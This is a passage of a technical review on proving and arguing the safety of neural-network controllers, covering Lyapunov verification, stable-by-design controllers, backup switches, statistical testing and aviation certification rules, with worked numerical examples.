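| Li and colleagues | Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Runs never leave a certain region | 58 hours |
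| Li and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof | Over a million simulated runs, all of which returned |

Korda's times exclude preparing the problem, which took more than two hours for 50 states and 100 neurons. The areas and volumes are products of quantities such as angles and speeds, so they can be compared only between methods tested on the same plant.

Even those comparisons can mislead, because volume multiplies the increase in width across every state variable. For the cart and pole, which has four state variables, the certified region has more than 330 times the volume of the best earlier one, equivalent to about 4.3 times the width in each direction. The paper's largest improvement, a factor of about 150,000 for the six-state drone, is equivalent to about 7.3 times the width. The researchers tested the drone's region with a strong search for counterexamples but didn't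 prove stability there.

Going from two to four state variables made verification take about 20,000 times as long. The 58-hour proof for the six-state drone is weaker than the others, because it shows that the drone stays within a region but not that it returns to hovering. For the 12-state drone, longer searches often still found states where V did not fall, although every simulated run returned.

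Li and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes bounds on a graphics processor. It took 4 seconds on an oscillator with two state variables, compared with almost 11 hours for the older dReal. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN also came first. The competition allows each tool at most six hours for a whole set of problems, less than a third of the time needed for the cart and pole.

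The competition includes much larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But verifying a classifier typically means checking whether small changes to one image can alter its output, which involves a single pass through the network and no plant. The tools also may not be able to verify every network in the competition.

OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16 and about 700,000 times as many as the 500-neuron network in Korda's tests, which has 10,000 weights. Its input is also much larger. Even a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, compared with four for the cart and pole.

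Faster computers alone are unlikely to close a gap of this size. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), whose method also runs on graphics processors, calls high-dimensional verification an open challenge across the field. A proof for a VLA would also need a model of the household objects it handles and how they look to the camera.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

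When a search ends without a certificate, the loop may be unstable, or the method may have been too weak to prove it stable. For the controller u = −1.75x − 1.75·ReLU(x), a search limited to multiples of x² fails although the loop is stable from every state. Separate sectors fail to prove the original example stable for any r above 1.2. A solver may also run out of time, and dReal returned no answer for the cart and pole.

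Raising the degree of the polynomials does not always help. Yarbrough and colleagues use a known example in continuous time,

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂,

where the dots denote rates of change. Every run returns to zero, but no polynomial Lyapunov function exists for the whole plane. While x₂ is above 1, x₁ grows. If x₂ starts at 10, x₁ becomes about 810 times larger before it shrinks, and if x₂ starts at 20, about nine million times larger. V must already be higher at the start than at this later peak, and no polynomial grows fast enough for that.

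The outlook is better on a bounded region, where Korda proves that a polynomial V exists if the loop already has a sufficiently smooth Lyapunov function of a certain kind. But the proof does not give the degree of V, so an engineer who has failed with degrees two, four and six still doesn't know whether degree eight would work.

A counterexample is more informative than a timeout, but it may only show that V is wrong. With V = x², x = 1 is a counterexample for the alternative controller, even though the run from there returns. In the original example, x = 1.55 is also a counterexample, and the run from there escapes. The engineer should therefore simulate the loop from each counterexample. If the run escapes, the policy or the claimed region has to change. If it returns, a better V may be enough.

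### What a certificate does not cover

The proof holds only for the plant described by the equations. Suppose the real plant multiplies the state by 1.6 at each step instead of 1.5. The escape point then moves from 1.5 to about 1.36, and a run starting at 1.45 escapes even though the certificate covers it. An engineer who expects such errors can look for a V that works for every multiplier between 1.4 and 1.6. In this example, V = x² works for |x| < 1.36.

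The proof can include disturbances in the same way. In the example, |x| never exceeds 1.4 if disturbances add at most 0.1 per step. Korda's method can also include disturbances, but this requires more variables. Both proofs cover only the errors that were included and bounded correctly.

Most of these proofs also assume that the policy receives the true state. In the example, suppose a camera makes every positive state look 0.3 larger than it is. A run that starts at 1.4, again inside the certified region, then moves to 1.45, 1.55 and 1.75 and escapes. If an engineer can bound the measurement error, the proof can allow for it. For a policy that reads whole images, equations for how the image changes rarely exist, which is the same obstacle as in the slope check at the target.

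Rounding is a smaller concern. Detailleur and colleagues' solver works to a tolerance of one part in a million. The Lyapunov function they print for a mass on a spring has tiny leftover terms that, taken literally, make it dip below zero within about 10⁻¹⁰ of the target. This error is too small to affect a real machine, but a strict proof would need exact arithmetic or a margin larger than the rounding error. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers. A result very close to the limit can therefore depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

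The proof does not cover states outside the certified region. The true region of attraction is often larger, as the researchers concluded for the iron ball. The certified region can also be smaller than the region the computer checked. For the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, Yarbrough and colleagues look for a V that falls everywhere in a square from −10 to 10. A run that starts at the corner (10, 10) leaves the square and reaches an x₁ of about 8,100 before it returns. A V checked only on the square therefore certifies only the starting points inside a level set that fits within the square, which excludes that corner.

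## Designing for stability or adding a backup controller

A certificate applies only to the trained network it was found for, so retraining the network means searching for a new one. An engineer can avoid this by deciding before training how to keep the loop stable. One option is to limit what the network can represent, so that every setting of its weights gives a stable loop. The other is to train the network without that limit and add a simpler controller that can correct or replace its commands.

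### Feeding the network only surprises

Youla and Kučera worked out the main method for limiting the network in the 1970s, for linear systems. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, extend it to nonlinear plants and neural networks. Their design works as follows:

1. A base controller that already stabilises the plant stays in place.
2. A model of the plant predicts each measurement. The controller subtracts the prediction from the sensor reading, and the difference is the "surprise".
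3. The network receives the surprise, and its output is added to the base controller's command. The network must itself be stable, so that its output dies away when the surprises do.

In the made-up plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, the expert's u = −x can serve as the base controller. The policy with s = 0.5 is this expert plus a learned part N:

π(x) = −x + N(x), with N(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) − 1.5·ReLU(−x − 1).

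Here N reads the state, so its output affects its own next input, and beyond x = 1.5 this feedback drives the state away. Suppose we keep the same N but give it the surprise instead,

e = x − (1.5x′ + u′),

where x′ and u′ are the state and command one step earlier. If the model is right, e contains only outside disturbances, which N cannot influence. Before the first measurement the controller predicts zero, so a start at 1.6 counts as a surprise of 1.6. The two versions then run as follows:

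| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N reads the state | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| N reads the surprise | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.2125 |

The first command is equally bad in both runs. After that, the second run has no more surprises, N outputs zero, and the expert halves the state at every step. If the actuator has no limit, the same happens from every starting state.

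Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a network with memory, for the learned part. Whatever a REN's weights are, two runs with the same inputs converge, and a small change in the inputs causes at most a proportionate change in the outputs. Ordinary gradient training therefore needs no stability check. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) points out that training can stop early and still leave a stable controller.

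### What the guarantee covers

Barbara and colleagues prove their strongest results for linear plants and for nonlinear plants whose full state the controller measures exactly. In these cases, any REN in this design gives a closed loop in which runs with the same inputs converge to each other. Conversely, every controller that produces such a loop has this form, provided the learned part may be any stable system of the same kind.

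The guarantee is weaker for a nonlinear plant with incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances. In one counterexample, two runs under the same constant disturbance never converged because they started from different states. The prediction error depended on the network's commands, which brought back the feedback that the design is meant to remove. Barbara and colleagues prove that disturbed runs still stay in a tube around the undisturbed run, with a width proportional to the largest disturbance.

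Galimberti and colleagues obtain similar results with a copy of the plant that runs on past commands alone. They present one theorem as an extension to unstable plants with a known stabilising controller, but it also assumes that small changes in the commands cause only limited changes in the plant's output. A linear plant meets this condition only if it is already stable. Any error in a copy of the made-up plant would keep growing. For such a plant, the engineer can correct the copy with each new measurement, as in the example above, or treat the plant and its base controller together as one stable plant.

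A wrong model also weakens the guarantee. If the real plant multiplies the state by 1.6 instead of 1.5, the surprise is no longer zero in a run without disturbances. It is 0.1 times the previous state, and the loop becomes

x⁺ = 0.6x + N(0.1x′).

N now influences its own input again. A linear N with a slope above 4 would make this loop unstable, but the N in the example has a slope of at most 1.5, so the loop is stable. Galimberti and colleagues prove more generally that, for a stable plant, the loop stays stable if the network amplifies its input by less than 1/γ, where γ is the amplification of the difference between plant and model. Engineers will rarely know γ, so Galimberti and colleagues suggest reducing the network's amplification until the loop is stable, which in practice the engineer would have to judge by testing.

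A faulty sensor does less harm here than it did with the original policy. If the sensor reads 0.3 too high everywhere, the state settles at −0.6 instead of the target. With the original policy, a similar error made the state escape when it started at 1.4.

Actuator limits are more serious. Suppose the actuator can push no harder than 1 and the state starts at 1.9. The expert alone would bring it back, but N turns the first command into −0.55 and the state moves to 2.3, where no allowed command can bring it back. The guarantee depends on the base controller being able to correct whatever the network adds, and a limited actuator may be too weak to make that correction.

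### What the stable designs gave up

Barbara and colleagues tested their design, the Youla-REN, on three simulated plants. In one test the objective penalized only the size of the commands, so the best-scoring policy was to do nothing, which leaves the loop unstable. The Youla-REN still learned to reduce the penalty well below the base controller's while keeping the loop stable.

In another test, the best possible controller was very close to instability. The researchers compared the Youla-REN with networks that were also added to a base controller but read the measurements directly. Some of these networks seemed stable over the 100 seconds used in training but became unstable in longer runs. The Youla-REN stayed stable and came close to the lowest possible cost.

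The last plant was a cart with a pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. Over the whole range, the Youla-REN performed almost as well as a fixed linear controller designed with knowledge of the mass. An ordinary network with memory, added to the same base controller, became unstable when the pole was light. Some networks trained without a base controller eventually performed about as well as the Youla-REN, but they needed much more training, and the best of them became unstable in runs longer than the training runs. On this plant, the stability guarantee therefore reduced performance little or not at all.

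Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, measured a clear loss. Their method requires a disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. After each training step, a program checks whether it can certify the margin for the new network. If it can't, a semidefinite program finds a similar network that passes, and training continues from there.

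They required a margin that tolerates gain factors from about 0.70 to 1.43, or a phase shift of 20°. This is well below the typical requirements of 6 decibels and 45°. The test plant was a flexible rod on a cart, and the highest possible reward was 4,000:

| Controller | Certified margin | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained networks | No | 3,000 |
| Network with projection | Yes | 2,250 |
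| Linear controller | Yes | 1,500 |

The margin reduced the reward by a quarter, but the certified network still received one and a half times the linear controller's reward. These are averages over only three training runs per controller. The certificate also applies to a simplified model with a rigid rod and unlimited force, while in the simulation the rod could bend and the force was limited to 20 newtons. A margin is meant to cover such differences, but Junnarkar and colleagues did not prove that this one was large enough.

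### Whether flexibility and proof conflict

These designs show that a class of controllers can be both flexible and provably stable. For linear plants and fully measured nonlinear ones, the Youla form includes every controller that makes runs converge in the required sense. Large enough RENs can approximate any stable system of the kind the form needs. The neural part also helped in practice, since a Youla controller with a linear learned part performed much worse on the cart with the uncertain pole.

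The undecidability results still hold, because they concern a test that would judge any finished network. The Youla design needs no such test because it produces only stable loops. It therefore offers little help with a policy already trained another way. An engineer could rewrite that policy as a base controller plus a part that reacts to surprises, but this part would contain the old policy in a loop with the plant model, and proving it stable would be much the same problem as before.

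The engineer instead needs to start with a stabilising controller and a model that predicts measurements well. Many aircraft and motors come with both. A VLA would need a model that predicts the next camera image closely enough for its errors to be informative. Barbara and colleagues say their method requires a good predictor, and they leave predictors for complex real-world systems to future work.

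The guarantee is also limited to stability. Galimberti and colleagues simulated robots whose base controllers took them to their destinations, and trained the learned part of the controller to avoid collisions on the way. The proof guarantees that the robots arrive, but whether they avoid collisions depends on how well training went.

### A backup that takes over in time

The Simplex arrangement, which dates from the 1990s, leaves the network unrestricted and adds a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A switch hands control to the backup before the plant's state leaves the backup's recovery set, the set of states from which the backup can still bring the plant back.

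If the actuator in the example can again push no harder than 1, no command can bring the plant back from beyond x = 2. A backup controller that applies −x up to that limit can return the plant to the target from any state in |x| < 2, which is therefore its recovery set.

A switch that waits until the state reaches 2 acts too late. The switch has to calculate where the network's next command would take the plant, and reject the command if the result lies outside the recovery set. With s = 0.5, the network takes a state x above 1 to 2x − 1.5, so the switch must reject its commands once x reaches 1.75. In the run from 1.6, the switch accepts the commands at 1.6 and 1.7. It gives control to the backup at 1.9, because the network's next command would take the state to 2.3, where the backup fails. The backup then takes the state through 1.85, 1.78, 1.66, 1.49 and 1.24 toward the target.

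Any delay in computing the alarm or starting the backup lowers the threshold:

| Extra delay, in steps | Switch before x reaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.625 |
| 2 | 1.5625 |
| 3 | 1.531 |

Under the network's control, the distance from the escape point at 1.5 doubles at each step, so each step of delay halves the gap between the escape point and the threshold. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes the same problem for a drone that checks only whether its next move hits a tree. The drone flies straight until it no longer has room to turn.

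The rule for returning control to the network also affects stability. Suppose the network takes over again as soon as the state is below 1.75. The backup moves a state of 1.75 or more to 1.625 or more, which is still beyond the network's escape point, so the network drives it outwards again. The state then stays between 1.5 and 2 forever, so the switch prevents a crash but the loop is not stable. Returning control only when |x| is at most 1 solves this.

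A wrong state estimate can make the switch act too late. Suppose the sensor reads 0.3 too low and the state starts at 1.7. The true state goes through 1.7, 1.75, 1.85 and 2.05, while the sensor reads 1.4, 1.45, 1.55 and 1.75. The switch acts on the fourth reading, when the state is already beyond recovery. If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 0.3, a threshold of 1.525 on the reading is early enough. A backup that uses the same faulty sensor will also settle at the wrong state, here 0.6 instead of the target.

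For a camera policy, the switch may have to rely on a learned alarm because nobody can calculate the recovery set. If the alarm fails to trigger when it should, the network stays in control. A false alarm brings in the backup unnecessarily, which is harmless for an arm that can pause but may be dangerous if the backup cannot control the plant from that state.

The arrangement can also waste the network's abilities. In the drone simulations described earlier, some networks recovered from attitudes from which the linear controller could not. If that linear controller were the backup, a switch that worked correctly would take control from the network in those states.

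### Keeping the camera in familiar views

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms that learn from camera images. Its safe set consists of gripper positions and orientations from which the policy can recognise the object needed for the task.

The method builds the set by slightly altering the poses in the demonstrations and using a 3D reconstruction of the scene to render what the camera would see from each new pose. One score falls as the object moves away from the centre of the image, and another falls as the image features, computed by the policy's own network, become less like those in the demonstrations. During a run, a recovery controller keeps the arm inside the set while changing the policy's command as little as it can.

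They tested a diffusion policy and a variant called crossway diffusion, on a simulated lifting task and on a real arm that sorted sweets. The shifted runs combined unfamiliar starting poses, disturbances during the run and new objects in the scene. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Usual conditions | Shifted | Usual, with recovery | Shifted, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
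| Diffusion, simulated | 70 | 35 | 99 | 89 |
| Diffusion, real arm | 68 | 45 | 85 | 83 |
| Crossway, simulated | 92 | 48 | 100 | 90 |
| Crossway, real arm | 62 | 42 | 86 | 84 |

Recovery raised success rates substantially on both robots, although the baseline is uncertain. For the simulated diffusion policy in usual conditions, the paper gives the best result as 70% in one place and 78% in another. The same policy succeeded in only 40% of 60 other runs, which is too far below 70% to be due to chance, and the paper does not explain the gap. Recovery also raised success when conditions had not shifted, so part of the gain probably comes from keeping the object in view, which helps under any conditions.

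Ahmed, Akash and Begum claim a guarantee that the policy achieves its best possible success rate from inside the safe set, but their printed equations do not support it. The recovery rule limits how fast the safety score may rise, whereas keeping the arm inside the set requires a limit on how fast the score falls. The set's border is also supposed to be where the score changes sign, but the score is a product of two non-negative numbers and so can never be negative. These may be misprints, and the experiments may have used correct versions.

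The method assumes that the arm can move in any direction and that no new object blocks the view. It would not suit a drone, which must tilt before it can move sideways. An error in the arm's measured pose would make the controller look up the wrong point in the safe set. A new lamp could cause a similar failure if the familiarity scores come from images drawn in advance, because a pose would keep its good score even though the real image had become unfamiliar.

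### Staying where the data are dense

A controller could also try to keep the plant in situations that are common in its training data. Checking only the next state is not enough, because a familiar state may lead inevitably to unfamiliar ones. *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) introduces a function that takes the whole future into account. If P(x, u) is the density of the data at state x and action u, the function G satisfies

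G(x, u) = max{ −log P(x, u), min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′) }.

−log P is large where data are rare. G therefore measures how rare the data are in the rarest situation that the run must pass through, even if every later action is the best available. The controller may choose only actions for which G is below a cut-off.

In the example, suppose the recordings cover all states with |x| below 3 equally well, with every command from −1 to 1. The state 2.3 is then well covered, but even the strongest push towards the target takes it to 2.45, 2.68 and then 3.01, which is outside the data. G therefore excludes 2.3 and allows only states up to 2, so the set it allows is almost the same as the backup's recovery set.

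The cut-off can be too loose or too strict. In Kang's example of a simulated one-legged hopper, a loose cut-off let the controller exploit errors in its learned model, and the hopper fell over. With a very strict cut-off, it stood still. With one in between, it hopped to its destination. In several simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and controlling blood glucose, the method also did better than a check on the density of single steps.

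In practice, a network has to learn G from the same data, so G can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Kang reports that the guarantee of staying within the data survives such errors but weakens as they grow. A wrong state estimate has a more direct effect, because the controller then looks up the density of the wrong state. States that are common in the data can also be unsafe, for example when many of the recordings include crashes.

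G also helps little once a disturbance has pushed the plant outside the data. In the original example, the recordings end at x = 1. If a gust moves the state to 1.6, every command is equally unfamiliar, including the one that would bring the state back into the data.

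## Making the case for approval without a general proof

After testing a policy, adding an alarm and perhaps proving something about a small region, an engineer must still convince someone else that the machine is safe enough to use. Aviation has written rules for this, which makes it easier to see where a neural network doesn't fit those rules.

### What conventional approval asks for

Aircraft software normally follows a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Developers write down what the software must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The tests must cover abnormal conditions, such as a sensor value outside its range. For the most critical software, developers also check that the tests exercise every decision in the code, because untested code may do something the requirements don't call for.

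A neural network can meet that last condition with hardly any testing. The code for a ReLU network consists of multiplications, additions and one decision, whether a neuron's input is positive. In the example with s = 0.5, a single test at x = 1.2 covers both outcomes of that decision, since one neuron is active and the other is not. The loop recovers from 1.2, so the test passes, but it fails from 1.6 because of the value of s, a stored number that no requirement mentions.

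Tracing requirements to their implementation has the same problem. "Recover from every start below 1.8" is a clear requirement, but nobody can identify which of a network's 10,000 weights implement it.

For a flight control law, engineers also compute gain and phase margins at many speeds, altitudes and loads across the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly. They can do this for a network by using its slope at each steady flight condition, but the result covers only small deviations from that condition. Near the target, the example policy has the same margins as the expert, which allow the actuator to lose 40% of its strength. After such a loss, the expert still recovers from every start, but the policy's escape point moves from 1.5 to 1.125.

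The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviews existing software, hardware and system standards and outlines what a new one would need. SAE International describes it as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, a 2025 paper, gives the main reason, which is that the old framework assumes requirements drive development, whereas data drive it in machine learning.

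EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which describes the European half of the committee, also says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is misleading for a small network with fixed weights, which always returns the same output for the same input. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) timed 40 such policies on a microcontroller. Each took between 10 and 259 microseconds per command, varying by less than 25 nanoseconds. Small networks can therefore supply the usual evidence about timing and memory, but they lack a specification of the function they compute.

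### What EASA asks for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence about the data and the training as well as the code, and calls this evidence learning assurance. In 2021, EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on sampled data performs adequately on unseen operational data (Aviation Today, 2021). A project by EASA and the company Daedalean proposed a W-shaped development process for learning assurance. The conventional V-shaped process runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds a middle stage for preparing data, training the model and checking the result.

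All of this evidence refers to an operational design domain, the written statement of the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Listing a separate range for each variable describes the domain poorly, because it allows combinations of values that may never have occurred in training. The domain should include the states that disturbances can produce as well as the intended starting states.

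In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions to put to an applicant: what the system should not be used for, whether the tests include abnormal and borderline cases, and how the operator will detect changes in the data or unexpected behaviour after approval. A monitor can compare airspeed with its permitted range, but it cannot directly check something that no sensor measures, such as a shifted load.

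EASA also asks whether the human role is realistic, and warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. In the example with a limited actuator, the run that starts at 1.6 passes the point of no return at step 3. At 50 commands a second, that is 60 milliseconds, too soon for anyone to react. A person can decide whether to begin a flight, but the switch to a backup controller has to be automatic.

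EASA says the amount of evidence should depend on the risk, but using AI cannot lower the expected level of safety. The pilots' association ECA is wary of how this will work in practice. Quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it objects to "black box" systems and says that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding.

### The rules in late 2026

These requirements are still proposals. EASA published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2), including systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. AVweb reported in September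 2026 that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

In June 2026 EASA released a concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation (Level 3), where the human user may be remote or absent. Consultation on the paper, which is guidance rather than law, ran until 12 August. A policy trained by behaviour cloning uses supervised learning, a technique within the first proposal. A policy that is trained by reinforcement learning, or that flies without a person able to intervene, appears to fall only under the concept paper.

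The industry standard meant to provide the detailed methods, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has been delayed repeatedly. An older version of the EUROCAE working group's page gave a target of 31 December 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave a new target of June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so publishing the standard alone will probably not settle how to approve policies trained this way.

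In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds similar uncertainty about how to confidently certify learned systems for flight control and collision avoidance.

### Sampling the whole loop

For a controller too complex to prove stable, statistical verification can supply part of the evidence. It tests the policy and a simulated plant together on randomly chosen runs, then states how often failures can occur. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, built it into training for a cart that balances a pole and a drone with 12 state variables:

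1. A linear controller and an approximate model provide a first region of starting states, shaped like an ellipsoid.
2. An evolution strategy trains the network. It tries random changes to the weights and moves them in the direction that improves the results.
3. The verifier draws a starting state uniformly from the region, along with any random noise used in that version, and simulates a run of fixed length. A run fails if it breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward.
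4. Failed runs go back into the training set. If there are none, the program enlarges the region and trains again.

After enough runs without a failure, the conclusion is that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ,

Pr(a sampled run fails) ≤ ε.

Curcio and colleagues set both δ and ε to 1%. If the number of independent runs is fixed in advance, 459 runs without a failure justify 99% confidence that the policy's probability of failure is at most 1%. That 99% applies to a single attempt at verification. If 20 successive policies each get an attempt, the engineer should require 99.95% confidence each time to keep 99% overall.

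The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the first region for the cart and 224 times for the drone. The cart has four state variables and the drone has 12, so in both cases the region became about 1.57 times as wide in each direction on average. Four drone policies trained by reinforcement learning had similar average rewards but broke the safety limits in 5% to 48% of runs from the smaller region.

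A limit of 1% is far from the usual target for failures that would destroy a large airliner, about one per billion flight hours. Showing that rate with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion simulated hours without a failure, in a simulator accurate enough to represent such rare events.

The length of the runs matters too. In the example, suppose a run counts as safe if |x| stays below 2 for eight steps. A run that starts at 1.501 passes, because x has reached only 1.756 by then, but it crosses the limit on the ninth step.

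### When the probability no longer applies

Suppose the verifier samples starts uniformly from |x| ≤ 1.4. Every run succeeds, so the 1% limit is correct. But 2.6% of the same starts fail if the real plant multiplies the state by 1.6 instead of 1.5. The failure rate rises to 36% if the machine also usually starts between 1.3 and 1.4. The limit applies only to the plant and the distribution of starting states used in the sampling.

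The noise in the samples represents only some sensor errors. In their robust version, Curcio and colleagues multiplied each sensor reading by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5%, so readings near zero had almost no noise. The samples also don't represent a sensor that always reads slightly too high.

Two drone policies from the first stage of training passed verification in one simulator but could not complete a course in a second simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to resemble the real aircraft. The researchers conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. The course may also have taken the drone outside the small region where the policies had been verified, so the failures do not show how much the change of simulator contributed.

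On the real drone, the final policy trained with noise followed its course accurately, even in the wind from a powerful fan. The linear controller, which had a mathematical certificate for its approximate model, failed in that wind.

Cao and colleagues found a clearer warning that a controller design can do better in verification and simulation but worse in real flight. They compared small networks that controlled the drone alone with networks that added a correction to a fixed linear controller. The correction design passed verification at all five network sizes, at both 50 and 100 commands a second. The networks acting alone passed at three sizes at 50 commands a second and four at 100. The correction design also did better in the manufacturer's simulator. On the real drone, it crashed at both rates, while the network acting alone completed the course.

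They blame the linear part, which depended on an inaccurate model and did not adapt. They tested only one selected policy of each type at each rate, so the comparison does not establish that such designs are generally worse, but it shows that the policy with the better verification result can perform worse in flight. Verification results also no longer hold once the network is compressed, because the compressed policy is a different function.

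### Whether a VLA can be verified

For a VLA, it is harder even to say which ability the tests should measure. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody can currently verify that these models perform physical reasoning. They separate understanding the task, such as recognising a cup and the instruction to lift it, from choosing an action that suits its weight and friction. Writing z_sem for the first kind of information and z_phys for the second, they say that VLA research assumes

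π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem),

meaning that the physical information hardly changes the right action.

They object that a success rate cannot test this assumption. A robot may succeed because it handles physics well, because it recognises the scene, or because the test resembles its training data. An object missing from the robot's demonstrations may still have appeared in the images used to train the underlying vision-language model. When RT-2, an early VLA, reached the right object but could not control a rolling pen, its developers blamed limited robot data. Chen and colleagues reply that the evidence fits their own explanation equally well.

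They also note that benchmarks leave out impossible, unsafe or contradictory instructions. The benchmarks therefore don't test whether training on robot actions has removed the original model's ability to recognise such instructions. This is a serious omission for approval, because conventional software has to pass tests with abnormal inputs.

The paper's title claims more than its text, which says that the assumption is untested under current methods, not untestable. The argument about missing physical information is strongest for the vision-language model before robot training, because demonstrations do contain the results of actions, and a policy that reads joint positions could detect a heavy load from the arm's lag behind its commands. Some benchmarks already change physical conditions while keeping the instruction fixed. *PAC Bench*, by Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, tests vision-language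 models separately on object properties, possible actions and physical constraints, although a correct answer about weight does not show that a robot can lift the object.

An approval authority may not need to know why a policy works if the tests represent the whole declared domain. Such tests may be feasible for a robot that sorts one type of box, but they are not feasible for a household robot. The reason for each of the household robot's successes therefore matters, because it determines which untested objects the robot can probably handle.

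Chen and colleagues propose changing the physical conditions while keeping the task the same, and changing the task while keeping the conditions the same. One suggestion is to ask the robot for "the heavier cup" and score its choice of cup separately from the lift. If the cups look identical, the testers must let the robot lift both first or tell it which one is full. Otherwise a wrong choice shows only that the robot lacked the information.

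### A sample argument for one drone

Suppose a company wants approval for a small drone that inspects empty storage tanks. A network reads 12 state variables and sets four rotor thrusts 50 times a second. A monitor can hand control to a linear backup. The company's argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The operational design domain is complete | Hazard analysis, flight logs, limits on load and wind and their combinations | Conditions nobody thought of, such as a bent propeller |
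| The training data cover the domain | Plots of each quantity and each pair | Behaviour between and beyond the recorded states |
| The drone runs the network that the company tested | Conventional software tests, timing measurements, a check of the stored weights | Small rounding differences |
| The loop is stable near hover | Eigenvalues and margins for each permitted load | Large deviations |
| Runs from the whole starting region stay within limits | Random simulated runs and a search for the worst case | Failures rarer than the sampling can exclude, and anything after the end of a run |
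| The simulator represents the drone | A second simulator and flights that compare predicted with measured motion | Faults and air currents absent from those flights |
| The monitor reacts in time | Recorded failures, with each alarm timed against the last recoverable state | Failures unlike the recorded ones |
| The backup can recover after every handover | A certified region for the backup and flight tests of the switch | Errors in the backup's model, and sensors it shares with the network |
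| The approval stays valid after changes | A rule that new weights or hardware require new tests | Gradual wear between inspections |

The failure rates of the network, monitor and backup together give a rough crash rate. Suppose the network would break a safety limit in 1% of flights, the monitor misses 5% of these cases, and the backup fails in 1% of handovers. If these events are independent, about six flights in 10,000 end in a crash. That may be acceptable in an empty tank, where a crash would destroy only the drone, but not above a crowd.

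The assumption that failures are independent is the weakest part of this calculation. If the network, the monitor and the backup all use the same position sensor, one false reading can make the network err, prevent the monitor from raising an alarm and send the backup to the wrong place. If that happened in one flight in 500, it would cause more crashes than everything else in the estimate, and a second, independent sensor would help more than further training.
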